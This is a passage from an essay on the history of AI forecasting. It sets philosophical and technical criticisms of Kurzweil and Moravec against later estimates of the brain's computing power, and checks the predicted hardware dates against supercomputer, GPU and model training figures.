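Searle's main target was the claim that machines would be conscious, which is what Kurzweil meant by "spiritual". He accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. He argued that a computer model of the brain would not be conscious, just as a perfect computer model of the stomach would not digest a pizza. He saw no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of something other than neurons, provided it had a real brain's power to cause consciousness, but he denied that running a program could supply that power.

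Kurzweil answered in a letter that *The New York Review of Books* printed in May with Searle's reply. He complained that Searle had treated his book as an extended reflection on Moore's law, when he had repeatedly called computing power "necessary but not sufficient" and had proposed to get the rest by studying the brain. He argued that the man in the Chinese Room is only the central processor. The understanding, in his view, belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would need to make, just as Kurzweil understood English although none of his neurons did. He also thought the story contradicted itself, because a competent questioner would soon expose anyone who did not understand the language.

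Searle replied that the whole system has no more access to the meanings of the symbols than the man has. Kurzweil had said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, not a simulation. Searle thought this phrase hid the problem, because a pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person at producing sums but does not have the thoughts a person has while adding.

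Kurzweil wrote a longer response for *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a collection published by the Discovery Institute in which he debated his critics. In July 2001 Amara Angelica posted extracts to the extropians list. In one of them Kurzweil argued that neurons also pass signals without knowing what the signals mean, so by Searle's reasoning the brain would not understand anything either. This shows that parts that understand nothing can make up a system that understands, but not that a program is such a system, because Searle credited the brain's understanding to its biology and not to any program it might run. Moravec also wrote to the magazine. In his *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, he attributed the disagreement to a gap between traditional philosophical intuitions and the new sciences of mind.

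Searle's argument does not affect the date at which a machine could do what people do. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that computers would do everything Kurzweil expected of them. If a machine passed the Turing test in 2029, took over scientific research and designed its successors, Searle would deny only that it understood what it was doing. The argument does not count against Bostrom's forecast either, because his definition of superintelligence does not require consciousness. The philosopher Colin McGinn took a similar position in his 1999 review of Kurzweil's and Moravec's books for *The New York Times*, accepting the technical claims but remaining skeptical about machine consciousness.

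Searle's argument matters much more for uploading. If he is right, a person who gave up a living brain to be scanned would leave behind a program that talked like them but experienced nothing. Getting the hardware sooner would then not help extropians who hoped to escape death this way.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to derive testable predictions from Searle's 1980 paper. When Searle wrote it, most AI researchers were building programs that manipulated symbols with suggestive names. One such program, SHRDLU, could obey an instruction to pick up a big red block, but only in its own small artificial world. Searle's paper implies that researchers were wrong to credit such programs with understanding. Armstrong and colleagues inferred that this approach would fail, that philosophical work on how symbols get their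 meaning would help engineers, and that a team building with brain-like components would beat an equally good team using ordinary programming. They counted the first two predictions as correct and the third as undecided.

Their evidence was the field's move away from hand-written symbolic programs after the 1980s. This shift supports the prediction about symbolic AI, but it hardly shows that philosophy helped. As they acknowledged, it also does not support the Chinese Room argument. Searle applied it to neural networks too, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

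### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Dreyfus began his attack on AI much earlier, in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He thought researchers had misunderstood how people think. In his view, people recognise objects largely through unconscious processes and use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, and a program that follows explicit rules can do neither. He also noticed that early successes in the field had repeatedly led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

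If human skill does not consist of rules, running rules faster will not produce it, and the price of computers is no guide to when AI will arrive. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata".

Armstrong and colleagues found Dreyfus's criticisms of the AI of his day remarkably accurate, and thought he was often right for the right reasons. They contrasted him with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organisers were leading experts who proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, predicted the next decades better. His mistake was to treat the limits of existing programs as the limits of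 digital computers. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay. Dreyfus later said he had never called these achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues thought his 1965 text strongly suggested a limit.

Kurzweil's letter about Searle also answers this kind of criticism. He agreed that human thought does not work like a conventional program. In his account, solutions emerge in the brain from millions of self-organising processes, which make people good at recognising subtle patterns, and he added that "we can build machines the same way". Dreyfus could therefore be right about human skill but wrong about digital machines, because a neural network running on a digital computer follows rules for adjusting the strengths of its connections, and nobody has to write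 down the rules for recognising a face.

### Lanier on software that does not improve

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Some were philosophical, such as the belief that people are only patterns of information. But he was most concerned by a prediction that rapid improvement would soon make computers masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. His objection to this prediction does not depend on his philosophy, and he wanted readers to judge the two separately.

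The objection is that real computers differ from the ideal computers of theory. Real ones break for reasons that people can't always work out, and they are hard to improve, partly because new programs have to work with old ones. Before machines can start designing their own successors, somebody must write the software that begins the process, and Lanier thought that people had shown "absolutely no evidence" of being able to do so. He thought believers got round this by assuming that software would evolve by itself, as animals did.

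Lanier did not think that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee. He asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or by nature. He considered this the most important question about the future of humanity if the forecasts of Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler had any credibility. If software is unwieldy by nature, faster chips give people larger programs that are just as fragile, and the price of computing cannot be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Vinge had called a similar possibility Murphy's Counterpoint in 1998. The *Los Angeles Times* piece *Jaron Lanier* repeats Lanier's joke that buggy software would more likely produce a "Planet of Help Desks". Lanier also expected bad software to keep radical life extension expensive even if everything else got cheaper.

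Lanier expected a program to win the annual Turing test competition within years. But he pointed out that a judge could mistake a computer for a person either because the computer had become more like a person or because people had become more like computers. He thought the second was already happening. In his view, Americans who borrowed money they did not need because credit-rating programs rewarded it were making themselves stupid to make the software look smart. His position is therefore compatible with a machine that fools judges by 2029, but not with one that can do everything people do by then, unless somebody first finds a much better way to make software.

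Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and that science cannot measure it, but attributed Lanier's doubts to "engineer's pessimism". He argued that people who struggle daily with a hard problem tend to miss how fast their whole field is moving. In 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. It would have taken ten thousand years at that pace, but if the amount transcribed doubles every year, the total passes a full genome in the fourteenth year. The internet had tens of thousands of nodes in the mid-1980s and grew to tens of millions after ten yearly doublings.

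These examples show that experts can underestimate exponential growth, but they do not resolve Lanier's question about software. Biochemists knew how to sequence a piece of the genome and how many pieces were left, whereas nobody knew how to write an intelligent program or what fraction of one existed. Armstrong and colleagues called this the difference between "grind" and "insight". Managers can predict fairly well how long a job will take if it needs only work and resources. It is much harder to predict when somebody will have a necessary new idea, such as the one needed to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. Armstrong and colleagues thought that most forecasts based on Moore's law assume that AI needs only grind.

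In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave evidence about software itself. Between 1985 and 2000, the price of speech-recognition software fell from $5,000 to $50, while its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. This is better evidence, although faster computers accounted for some of the gain. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier denied that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up.

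The extropians disagreed about Lanier's essay when it appeared in September 2000. Molloy (2000) asked on the list who would dispute that software had failed to keep up with hardware, adding, "No news there". He thought Lanier had focused on his own field and paid too little attention to robotics, but Dan Fabulich called the essay "a fantastically good piece of work".

### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

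Eleven years later, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves (2011) gave a more specific reason why the software would be late. They expected a singularity to be "a very long time coming", though they did not claim it was impossible. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that to get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these by 2045.

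Allen and Greaves argued that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", as quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). The closer scientists look, the more variation they find between neurons, and each discovery raises further questions. Allen and Greaves called this effect the "complexity brake". If it is real, Kurzweil's extrapolation fails even if brain scanners improve exactly as he predicted, because doubling the data does not double what scientists understand. All of neuroscience would have to speed up enormously to meet his dates.

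Copying a brain without understanding it might avoid the problem. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that Allen was wrong on this point because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this reply with an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also reports. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, which also requires knowing how the parts work together. Likewise, a brain scan records where the neurons are but not how each one responds to its neighbours. Cannon is right that copying a brain requires much less theory than designing one, but copying still requires an accurate model of every type of neuron, so part of the brake applies.

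Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored arguments Kurzweil had already published. Kurzweil also repeated his argument from the small size of the genome. That small size is a good reason to think the brain's basic design is compact, but a compact design can be hard to work out. Biologists had the full human genome by then and still could not tell from it how a brain develops.

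On software, Kurzweil cited a report by President Obama's science advisers about a standard production planning problem. Solving it would have taken a computer 82 years in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example refutes the claim that software never improves as fast as hardware. Mathematicians could measure every gain because they had a precise statement of the planning problem, but nobody could yet precisely state the problem Allen and Greaves were writing about.

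Allen and Greaves's case is weakest where it assumes that building a mind requires a prior science of minds. Kurzweil had also described large neural networks that would learn by reading, and Moravec had pointed to programs that learned from examples what programmers could not build by hand. If machines can acquire intelligence through training, the complexity brake slows neuroscience but not necessarily AI. If they cannot, and the brake is as strong as Allen and Greaves believed, no machine will match people in 2029, whatever the price of computing. A machine that did everything people do by 2029 would therefore refute their expectation, but Searle could accept it without changing his mind.

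### The Stanford symposium and Joy's warning

In April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter convened a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Kurzweil and Moravec argued that progress would be rapid. John Holland and John Koza, who had pioneered computer programs that imitate evolution, were more doubtful. The other speakers were Joy, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, and the astronomer Frank Drake, who searched for extraterrestrial signals.

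Afterwards the extropians discussed who had been left out of the panel. One subscriber reported that Hofstadter had admitted to stacking it by inviting nobody from the anti-technology movement, which left Joy to represent that side alone. Another, who had been in the audience, thought it mattered more that the panel included nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. He put Searle in that camp, although Searle had allowed for artificial brains made of other materials. The panel therefore debated when machines would match people and what to do about it, with nobody to argue that they never could.

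Holland told the audience that scientists understood little about intelligence and would not get far without much better theory. He compared AI to fusion power, saying governments had spent billions on it over five decades without success because the theory was not good enough. Kurzweil claimed that something like Moore's law also applied to software. The extropian in the audience was eager to hear why, but when Holland asked, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

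Koza's objection, as the same listener remembered it, was that his evolving programs needed about 10^15 operations to learn something equivalent to one second of brain activity, which took months on a standard personal computer. Kurzweil replied that a program needs to learn a skill only once, after which people can copy it indefinitely. A machine with the power that Kurzweil attributed to the brain would also perform 10^15 operations in a twentieth of a second, so if his hardware forecast came true, it would remove Koza's obstacle but not Holland's.

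A listener asked Kurzweil and Moravec whether the computers of 2000 could run an intelligent program sent back from a century in the future. Both seemed to think that the machines lacked the storage and the speed. The listener could see why storage might be a problem but wondered, much as McCarthy had in 1976, why the program could not run very slowly. Kelly rejected the symposium's premise and expected machines to fill many specialised roles, as the calculator had, without any one of them replacing people altogether.

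Joy had just published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* as a cover article in *Wired*. He accepted the forecasters' trends and expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, which he thought was enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. Unlike them, he did not welcome this. He warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all copy themselves, so a single accident or attack might spread beyond anyone's control. He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous research.

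At Stanford, Joy concentrated on disease. He argued that people would soon be able to engineer deadly pathogens in their basements, and that only a few of the world's many disturbed people would have to do it. The extropian listener recalled him putting the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50%. Joy gave few details of how giving up research would work, beyond pointing to arms-control treaties with inspections and to strict liability for companies. The listener thought many of Joy's concerns were valid but found his approach scaremongering and authoritarian. The listener was even harder on Merkle, who agreed with the extropians about technology but answered Joy mainly with jokes. Merkle made one technical suggestion, that tiny machines could receive their instructions by broadcast instead of carrying them, so that they could not multiply on their own. The listener replied that anyone who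 broke into the system could then broadcast bad instructions.

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real. He supported limits on particular dangerous applications, but argued that banning whole fields would deprive people of the benefits and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. They disagreed about policy, but neither questioned the predicted dates. Joy's warning depends less on those dates than it appears to. If Lanier and Allen were right about software, robots that could replace people would come much later, but people could engineer a disease without them.

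## Did brain-equivalent hardware arrive on schedule?

Most of the critics did not challenge the hardware dates, though these are the easiest part of the forecasts to check. Checking them requires comparing the computing power that people could buy in a given year, which is well known, with the computing power of a brain, which is uncertain.

### Estimates of the brain since the 1990s

The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written by a philosopher working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this computing power, which he measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition, on numbers stored in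 a form of scientific notation.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. His central figure is ten times Moravec's, a twentieth of Kurzweil's and a hundredth of Bostrom's upper bound. All three older estimates fall within the range he found plausible, 10^13 to 10^17.

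He relied most on counting the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he assumed that each receives between 0.1 and 1 signal a second:

(10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1) = 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.

One addition is enough to represent a signal that only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount. A hundred operations per signal would cover more complicated synaptic behaviour and some models of learning, which brings the top of the range to 10^17. A program must also compute when each neuron fires. Simple models of a neuron need about 100 operations a second and detailed ones about a million, so 10^11 neurons again need between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second.

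The biggest correction to the 1990s figures is to the firing rate. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse, and Kurzweil 200. Carlsmith considered such rates far too high, mainly because firing uses energy. He cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of only 1.8 firings a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With Carlsmith's rates, Kurzweil's multiplication gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, and Bostrom's gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15. Both are closer to Moravec's figure, which did not depend on a firing rate.

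This does not make Moravec's method right. Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates based on the retina because it differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly how much computing the retina's work requires. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells need far more computing than Moravec estimated, though Carlsmith treated them as weak evidence.

The brain's energy supply suggests an upper limit on its computing speed. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary computer erases at least one bit with every operation, and several of Carlsmith's experts doubted that the brain performs more operations per erased bit than a computer does. He accepted their judgement but pointed out that the resulting limit of 7 × 10^21 operations a second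 is not a strict physical one, since a computation can in principle erase very few bits.

More recent papers have not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number and multiplies it by 10 to 100 to account for the brain's efficiency. The result is 10^24 operations a year, or about 3 × 10^16 a second, with a factor of 100 allowed in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature, and attributes the spread to the fact that the question "has no canonical answer". Two of these three papers start from Carlsmith's estimate, so the rough agreement among them adds little to his evidence.

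*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher figures, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 operations per second by one method and 6.24 × 10^18 by another. The first range uses the highest rate at which a neuron can physically fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Its lower end matches 86 billion neurons firing 1,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per firing. A real brain could not sustain anything close to that firing rate, so the range is better read as a maximum capacity than as a measure of normal activity.

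### What has to be copied, and what counts as an operation

The estimates differ mainly because people disagree about how much of the brain's detail matters. In a 2008 study of uploading, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons and 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. Carlsmith reports that participants in a workshop on the subject mostly expected the necessary level of detail to take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

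*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists the necessary level of detail as unresolved. It distinguishes a simulation, which gives the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. An AI that does everything people do would not have to be an emulation, but an upload would. The very high estimates therefore matter more to the extropians' hopes of escaping death than to the arrival of human-level AI.

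People who agree about the biology can still count the required operations differently. Carlsmith's range is for a program that does work only when a signal arrives. A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond needs 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second for the same brain, nearly all of them on synapses that have received no signal.

The operations also differ. Moravec counted computer instructions, Bostrom counted bits, and Carlsmith counted floating-point operations, which may handle numbers of 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits. A chip can do many more operations a second when the numbers are short. Studies suggest that the strength of a synapse carries only a few bits, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. If he is right, counting only 32-bit operations underrates modern machines.

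Estimating computing power by counting parts can give a figure that is far too high or far too low. Carlsmith tried it on Nvidia's V100, an AI chip with about 20 billion transistors that runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might multiply those numbers and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations a second. It actually performs about 10^14, which is 200,000 times fewer. On the other hand, one research group's model of a single cortical neuron needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, which would mean 10^21 for the whole brain.

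A working copy of a brain would settle much of this, but nobody has one even for a worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020, no simulation yet behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could report only models that reproduce specific behaviours.

### The supercomputers

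Bostrom's dates were for the fastest machines in the world, whose speeds are public. The standard test, Linpack, times a computer solving a large set of equations with 64-bit arithmetic. The table gives the year in which a machine first exceeded each speed on Linpack. Bostrom did not publish a date for 10^16, so the window for that speed comes from applying his method to his 1997 starting point.

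| Operations a second | First machine to reach it | Year | Bostrom's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L (United States) | 2005 | 2004–2008 |
| 10^16 | K computer (Japan) | 2011 | 2010–2017 |
| 10^17 | Summit (United States) | 2018 | 2015–2024 |

Both of Bostrom's predictions were correct. Supercomputer speeds doubled about every fifteen months between December 1997 and June 2018, midway between the two rates he had assumed. The second prediction held even though he had warned that Moore's law would have little predictive power after 2012. His upper bound was also a strict test, because it counted each of the five bits in a signal as a separate operation. If one operation can handle the whole signal, the upper bound falls to 5 × 10^16 operations a second, which China's Sunway TaihuLight passed in 2016.

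Part of the increase came from higher spending. Bostrom mentioned American machines costing $85 million and $94 million, while Carlsmith gives about $1 billion for the Japanese machine Fugaku and its development. By Bostrom's later measure of what $100 million would buy, Fugaku provided 4 × 10^16 operations a second in 2020, below his upper bound. Frontier, an American machine, cost about $600 million and reached 1.1 × 10^18 in 2022, or about 1.8 × 10^17 for each $100 million. On this measure too, hardware therefore passed his upper bound two years before his window ended.

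He had also allowed up to ten years for such power to reach AI researchers, but it took much less. In 2020 Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 graphics processors that it had built for the AI company OpenAI. If each processor matched Carlsmith's figure for the V100, together they could perform up to 10^18 low-precision operations a second.

The Blue Brain project's level of detail would need 2 × 10^19 operations a second, and no supercomputer had come close to that on the Linpack benchmark by 2022. El Capitan, which became the fastest in late 2024, reached 1.7 × 10^18. Growth in supercomputer speeds had by then slowed to about one doubling every two years, which would put 2 × 10^19 in the early 2030s. With 16-bit arithmetic, however, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can together perform about 10^20 operations a second. It is doubtful that they could run a detailed brain model at that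 speed, because they would also have to exchange data fast enough.

Moravec's early forecasts for large machines had mixed results. In 1976 he expected 10^12 operations a second to cost about $1 million by around 1986. The machine that the US government ordered in 1998 cost $8.5 million per 10^12 operations a second. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 and got over 10^13 for about $6 million, or $600,000 per 10^12. The price must have fallen below $1 million between 2000 and 2004, about fifteen years late. But in 1988 he had also forecast that a $10 million machine would reach 10^13 operations a second by 2010, and the Virginia Tech cluster did so six years early.

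### What $1,000 bought in 2019 and 2025

Testing the forecasts for affordable machines involves more choices. Graphics processors give these forecasts their best chance of being right because they offer by far the most arithmetic for the money. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Super, released in July 2019 for $699, could perform 1.1 × 10^13 operations a second at 32 bits and, in circuits designed for neural networks, 8.9 × 10^13 at 16 bits. The RTX 5080, released in January 2025 for $999, could perform 5.6 × 10^13 at 32 bits and 2.3 × 10^14 at 16 bits. Both can also do 4-bit arithmetic, four times as fast as at 16 bits.

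A forecaster's $1,000 in 1999 was equivalent to about $1,540 in 2019 and about $1,910 in early 2025, after adjusting for consumer price inflation.

| Operations a second per $1,000 | 2019 card | 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, at the price of the day | 1.6 × 10^13 | 5.6 × 10^13 |
| 32-bit, in 1999 dollars | 2.5 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| 16-bit, in 1999 dollars | 2.0 × 10^14 | 4.3 × 10^14 |
| 4-bit, in 1999 dollars | 7.9 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^15 |

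These are the chips' peak speeds, and programs usually run slower. The prices also exclude the computer that houses the card, which might double the cost.

Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14 operations a second. At 16-bit precision, $1,000 bought that speed in 2019, slightly before the "2020s" of his abstract. At 32-bit precision, $1,000 in 1999 dollars bought it in 2025. Without the inflation adjustment, or with the rest of the computer included, reaching it takes about one more doubling in speed per dollar, which would probably still come before his outer limit of 2030. Moravec was right about speed by his own estimate of the brain, and few long-range price forecasts are this accurate. His 1988 forecast of 10^13 operations a second in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 came true more than ten years early.

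Moravec's own distinction between universal and specialised computers raises one objection to counting a graphics processor's full speed. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else. A graphics processor is much more flexible than Deep Blue's chips, but it reaches full speed only when it can run thousands of similar calculations side by side. Vision programs and neural networks, which Moravec had in mind, work that way. The objection would be serious if a mind needed long chains of steps that depend on one another.

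### The memory that did not keep up

Moravec also specified how much memory a brain-equivalent machine would need, and he was wrong about how much affordable computers would have. His ratio of one megabyte per MIPS requires 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16,000, which is too little by a factor of about 6,000. At 32-bit precision, the card has one byte of memory for every 3,500 operations per second.

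Bostrom relied on the same historical ratio and concluded that speed would limit brain simulations more than memory would. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware limits on simulations the size of a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the rate at which processors can exchange data. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

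Carlsmith also calculated that storing one byte for each synapse would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100 chips, or $30 million to $300 million at his price of about $10,000 each. Supercomputers are less affected, since Fugaku has about 5 billion megabytes of memory, fifty times the amount Moravec called for. The shortage therefore barely affects Bostrom's dates, but it counts against any claim that a $1,000 machine equals a brain in every respect. However, a program that does a brain's work without storing a byte for each synapse might need much less memory.

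### What a slower doubling time did to Kurzweil's date

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 device, in 1999 dollars, would perform 2 × 10^16 operations a second. In 2019 that much money bought about 10^14 operations a second at 32-bit precision, about 200 times less than he predicted. Using lower precision narrowed the gap to a factor of 25 at 16 bits and about 6 at 4 bits, but did not close it. By early 2025 hardware at that price still fell short of his 2019 figure by a factor of 46 at 32 bits, 12 at 16 bits and 3 at 4 bits.

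Kurzweil's high 1999 estimate of the brain's computing power accounts for much of the shortfall. If he had used his 2024 figure of 10^14 operations per second, his prediction for 2019 would have come true almost exactly, even at 32-bit precision. With Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, the hardware would have fallen short by a factor of ten at 32 bits and only slightly at 16. But the higher estimate was part of the prediction he published.

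The other cause was the pace. The table shows how doubling times longer than the one year he assumed change the result.

| Doubling time | Improvement between 1999 and 2019 | Millionfold improvement reached in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,000,000 times | 2019 |
| 18 months | 10,000 times | 2029 |
| 24 months | 1,000 times | 2039 |
| 30 months | 256 times | 2049 |

Kurzweil's shortfall of 200 at 32 bits corresponds to an average doubling time of about nineteen months.

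Progress within one kind of chip has been slower than that. At 32-bit precision, the 2025 card offers 4.4 times as much computing per inflation-adjusted dollar as the 2019 card, or one doubling every two and a half years. Two products are a small sample, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, found about the same rate, without adjusting for inflation, across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021.

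Much of the faster long-run growth came from changes in what people were buying. The Virginia Tech cluster of 2004 provided about 1.7 × 10^9 operations a second per $1,000, and by Carlsmith's figures a V100 provided about 10^13 in 2020, a doubling every fifteen months. But about three of those twelve and a half doublings came from using 16-bit numbers, and the V100's price does not cover a whole computer. Kurzweil could reasonably count the move to graphics processors as the kind of change in approach that his law predicts. The move to shorter numbers is different because it cannot be repeated many times, and a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more.

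The last table gives the year in which $1,000 in 1999 money buys the computing power in each brain estimate, starting from the 2025 card and assuming this slower pace of one doubling every two and a half years.

| Computing power of the brain | At 32 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec in 1998, Kurzweil in 2024) | 2025 | By 2019 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 2033 | 2028 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil in 1999) | 2044 | 2039 |
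| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper bound) | 2050 | 2045 |

The 16-bit dates may be too early, since the two cards differ by only about one doubling at that precision over five and a half years. Kurzweil's device cost four times as much, so it would arrive five years before the dates in his row, in 2039 or 2034, which is fifteen to twenty years later than he predicted. The success of Moravec's prediction depends heavily on his low estimate of the brain's computing power. With Carlsmith's figure, the prediction would meet its 2030 limit at 16 bits and miss it by about three years at 32. With either of the larger figures, it would miss by nine years or more.

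## Did intelligence follow from the hardware?

Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2005, and $1,000 machines reached it between 2019 and 2025. Moravec and Bostrom expected capable software to follow soon after the hardware. Bostrom argued that AI had stalled in the 1970s and 1980s because computers were too slow, so "the cause of AI's past failure" would disappear once machines matched the brain's speed.

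AI made no dramatic advance in 2005. The current boom is usually dated to 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That was seven years later, within the decade that Bostrom allowed for AI laboratories to get hold of the fastest machines. But AlexNet's makers trained it on two consumer graphics cards, whose combined speed was far below Moravec's figure for the brain. The boom therefore came at about the predicted time, but brain-equivalent hardware did not cause it.

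### The learning method that Bostrom passed over

AlexNet was a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learned by backpropagation, in which a computer compares the network's answer with the right one, works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and changes each connection slightly to reduce the error.

In 1998, Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. It also needs an exact error for every output neuron, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside specialised tasks. His leading alternative, taken from neuroscience, was Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together, so nobody has to supply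 right answers. He thought it would need to be combined with learning from rewards, and perhaps with rules not yet discovered.

This was a fair description of the 1990s. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalled that researchers could then train networks only about three layers deep, because the error signal faded or grew out of control as it passed back through more layers. Even in 2007 they had no standard way to turn much more computing into better results. That year's winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. Its makers had spare computing power, but using it to train a single larger neural network would have helped them little.

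Bostrom's remark was wrong as a forecast. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a way to give deep networks useful starting values, and over the next few years researchers learned to train much larger ones. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, also overcame the problem of feedback. They learn by predicting the next word of a text, so the text provides the right answer for each prediction. Bostrom had guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning rules by 2012. That year, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest using backpropagation, the method he had passed over.

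He was right, more broadly, to doubt that anyone would reach superintelligence through projects like CYC, whose staff had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules by hand, and to expect more from systems that learn. Kurzweil had also favoured copying the brain, though he listed large networks that learn by reading as another route. Moravec's argument fits the result best, because he had said that faster machines would let programs learn what programmers could not build, and this did not depend on discoveries in neuroscience.

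### Training a mind and running one

The forecasters estimated the brain's speed in operations per second, as a measure of how fast a computer would need to be to run a mind that already exists. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, however long the training takes.

A speed can be turned into a total by multiplying it by time. Someone aged 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds, which gives:

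10^9 seconds × 10^14 operations a second (Moravec) = 10^23 operations

10^9 seconds × 2 × 10^16 operations a second (Kurzweil in 1999) = 2 × 10^25 operations.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, OpenAI used about 10^23 operations to train GPT-3. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 2 × 10^25. Alexander also reports Epoch's finding that the computing used to train the leading models grows by a factor of about 3.6 each year. If growth continued at that rate from GPT-4, the largest training runs of 2026 would take about 10^27 operations.

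| Training or lifetime | Total operations |
|---|---|
| 32 years of life at Moravec's speed | 10^23 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 10^23 |
| 32 years of life at Kurzweil's speed | 2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 |
| Largest runs of 2026 (projected) | About 10^27 |

Writers use "FLOPs" for both a number of operations and operations per second, so the two are easy to confuse. A machine running at 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's estimate of the speed needed to match a human brain, would need more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4.

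Training GPT-3 took about as much computing as a human brain does in 32 years by Moravec's estimate, and training GPT-4 took about as much by Kurzweil's. Neither model could do everything a 32-year-old can. If the estimates of the brain are roughly right, the training methods of 2020 and 2023 produced less general ability per operation than a human upbringing does. But evolution had shaped the brain's layout and drives before birth, and the calculation leaves out whatever computing that took.

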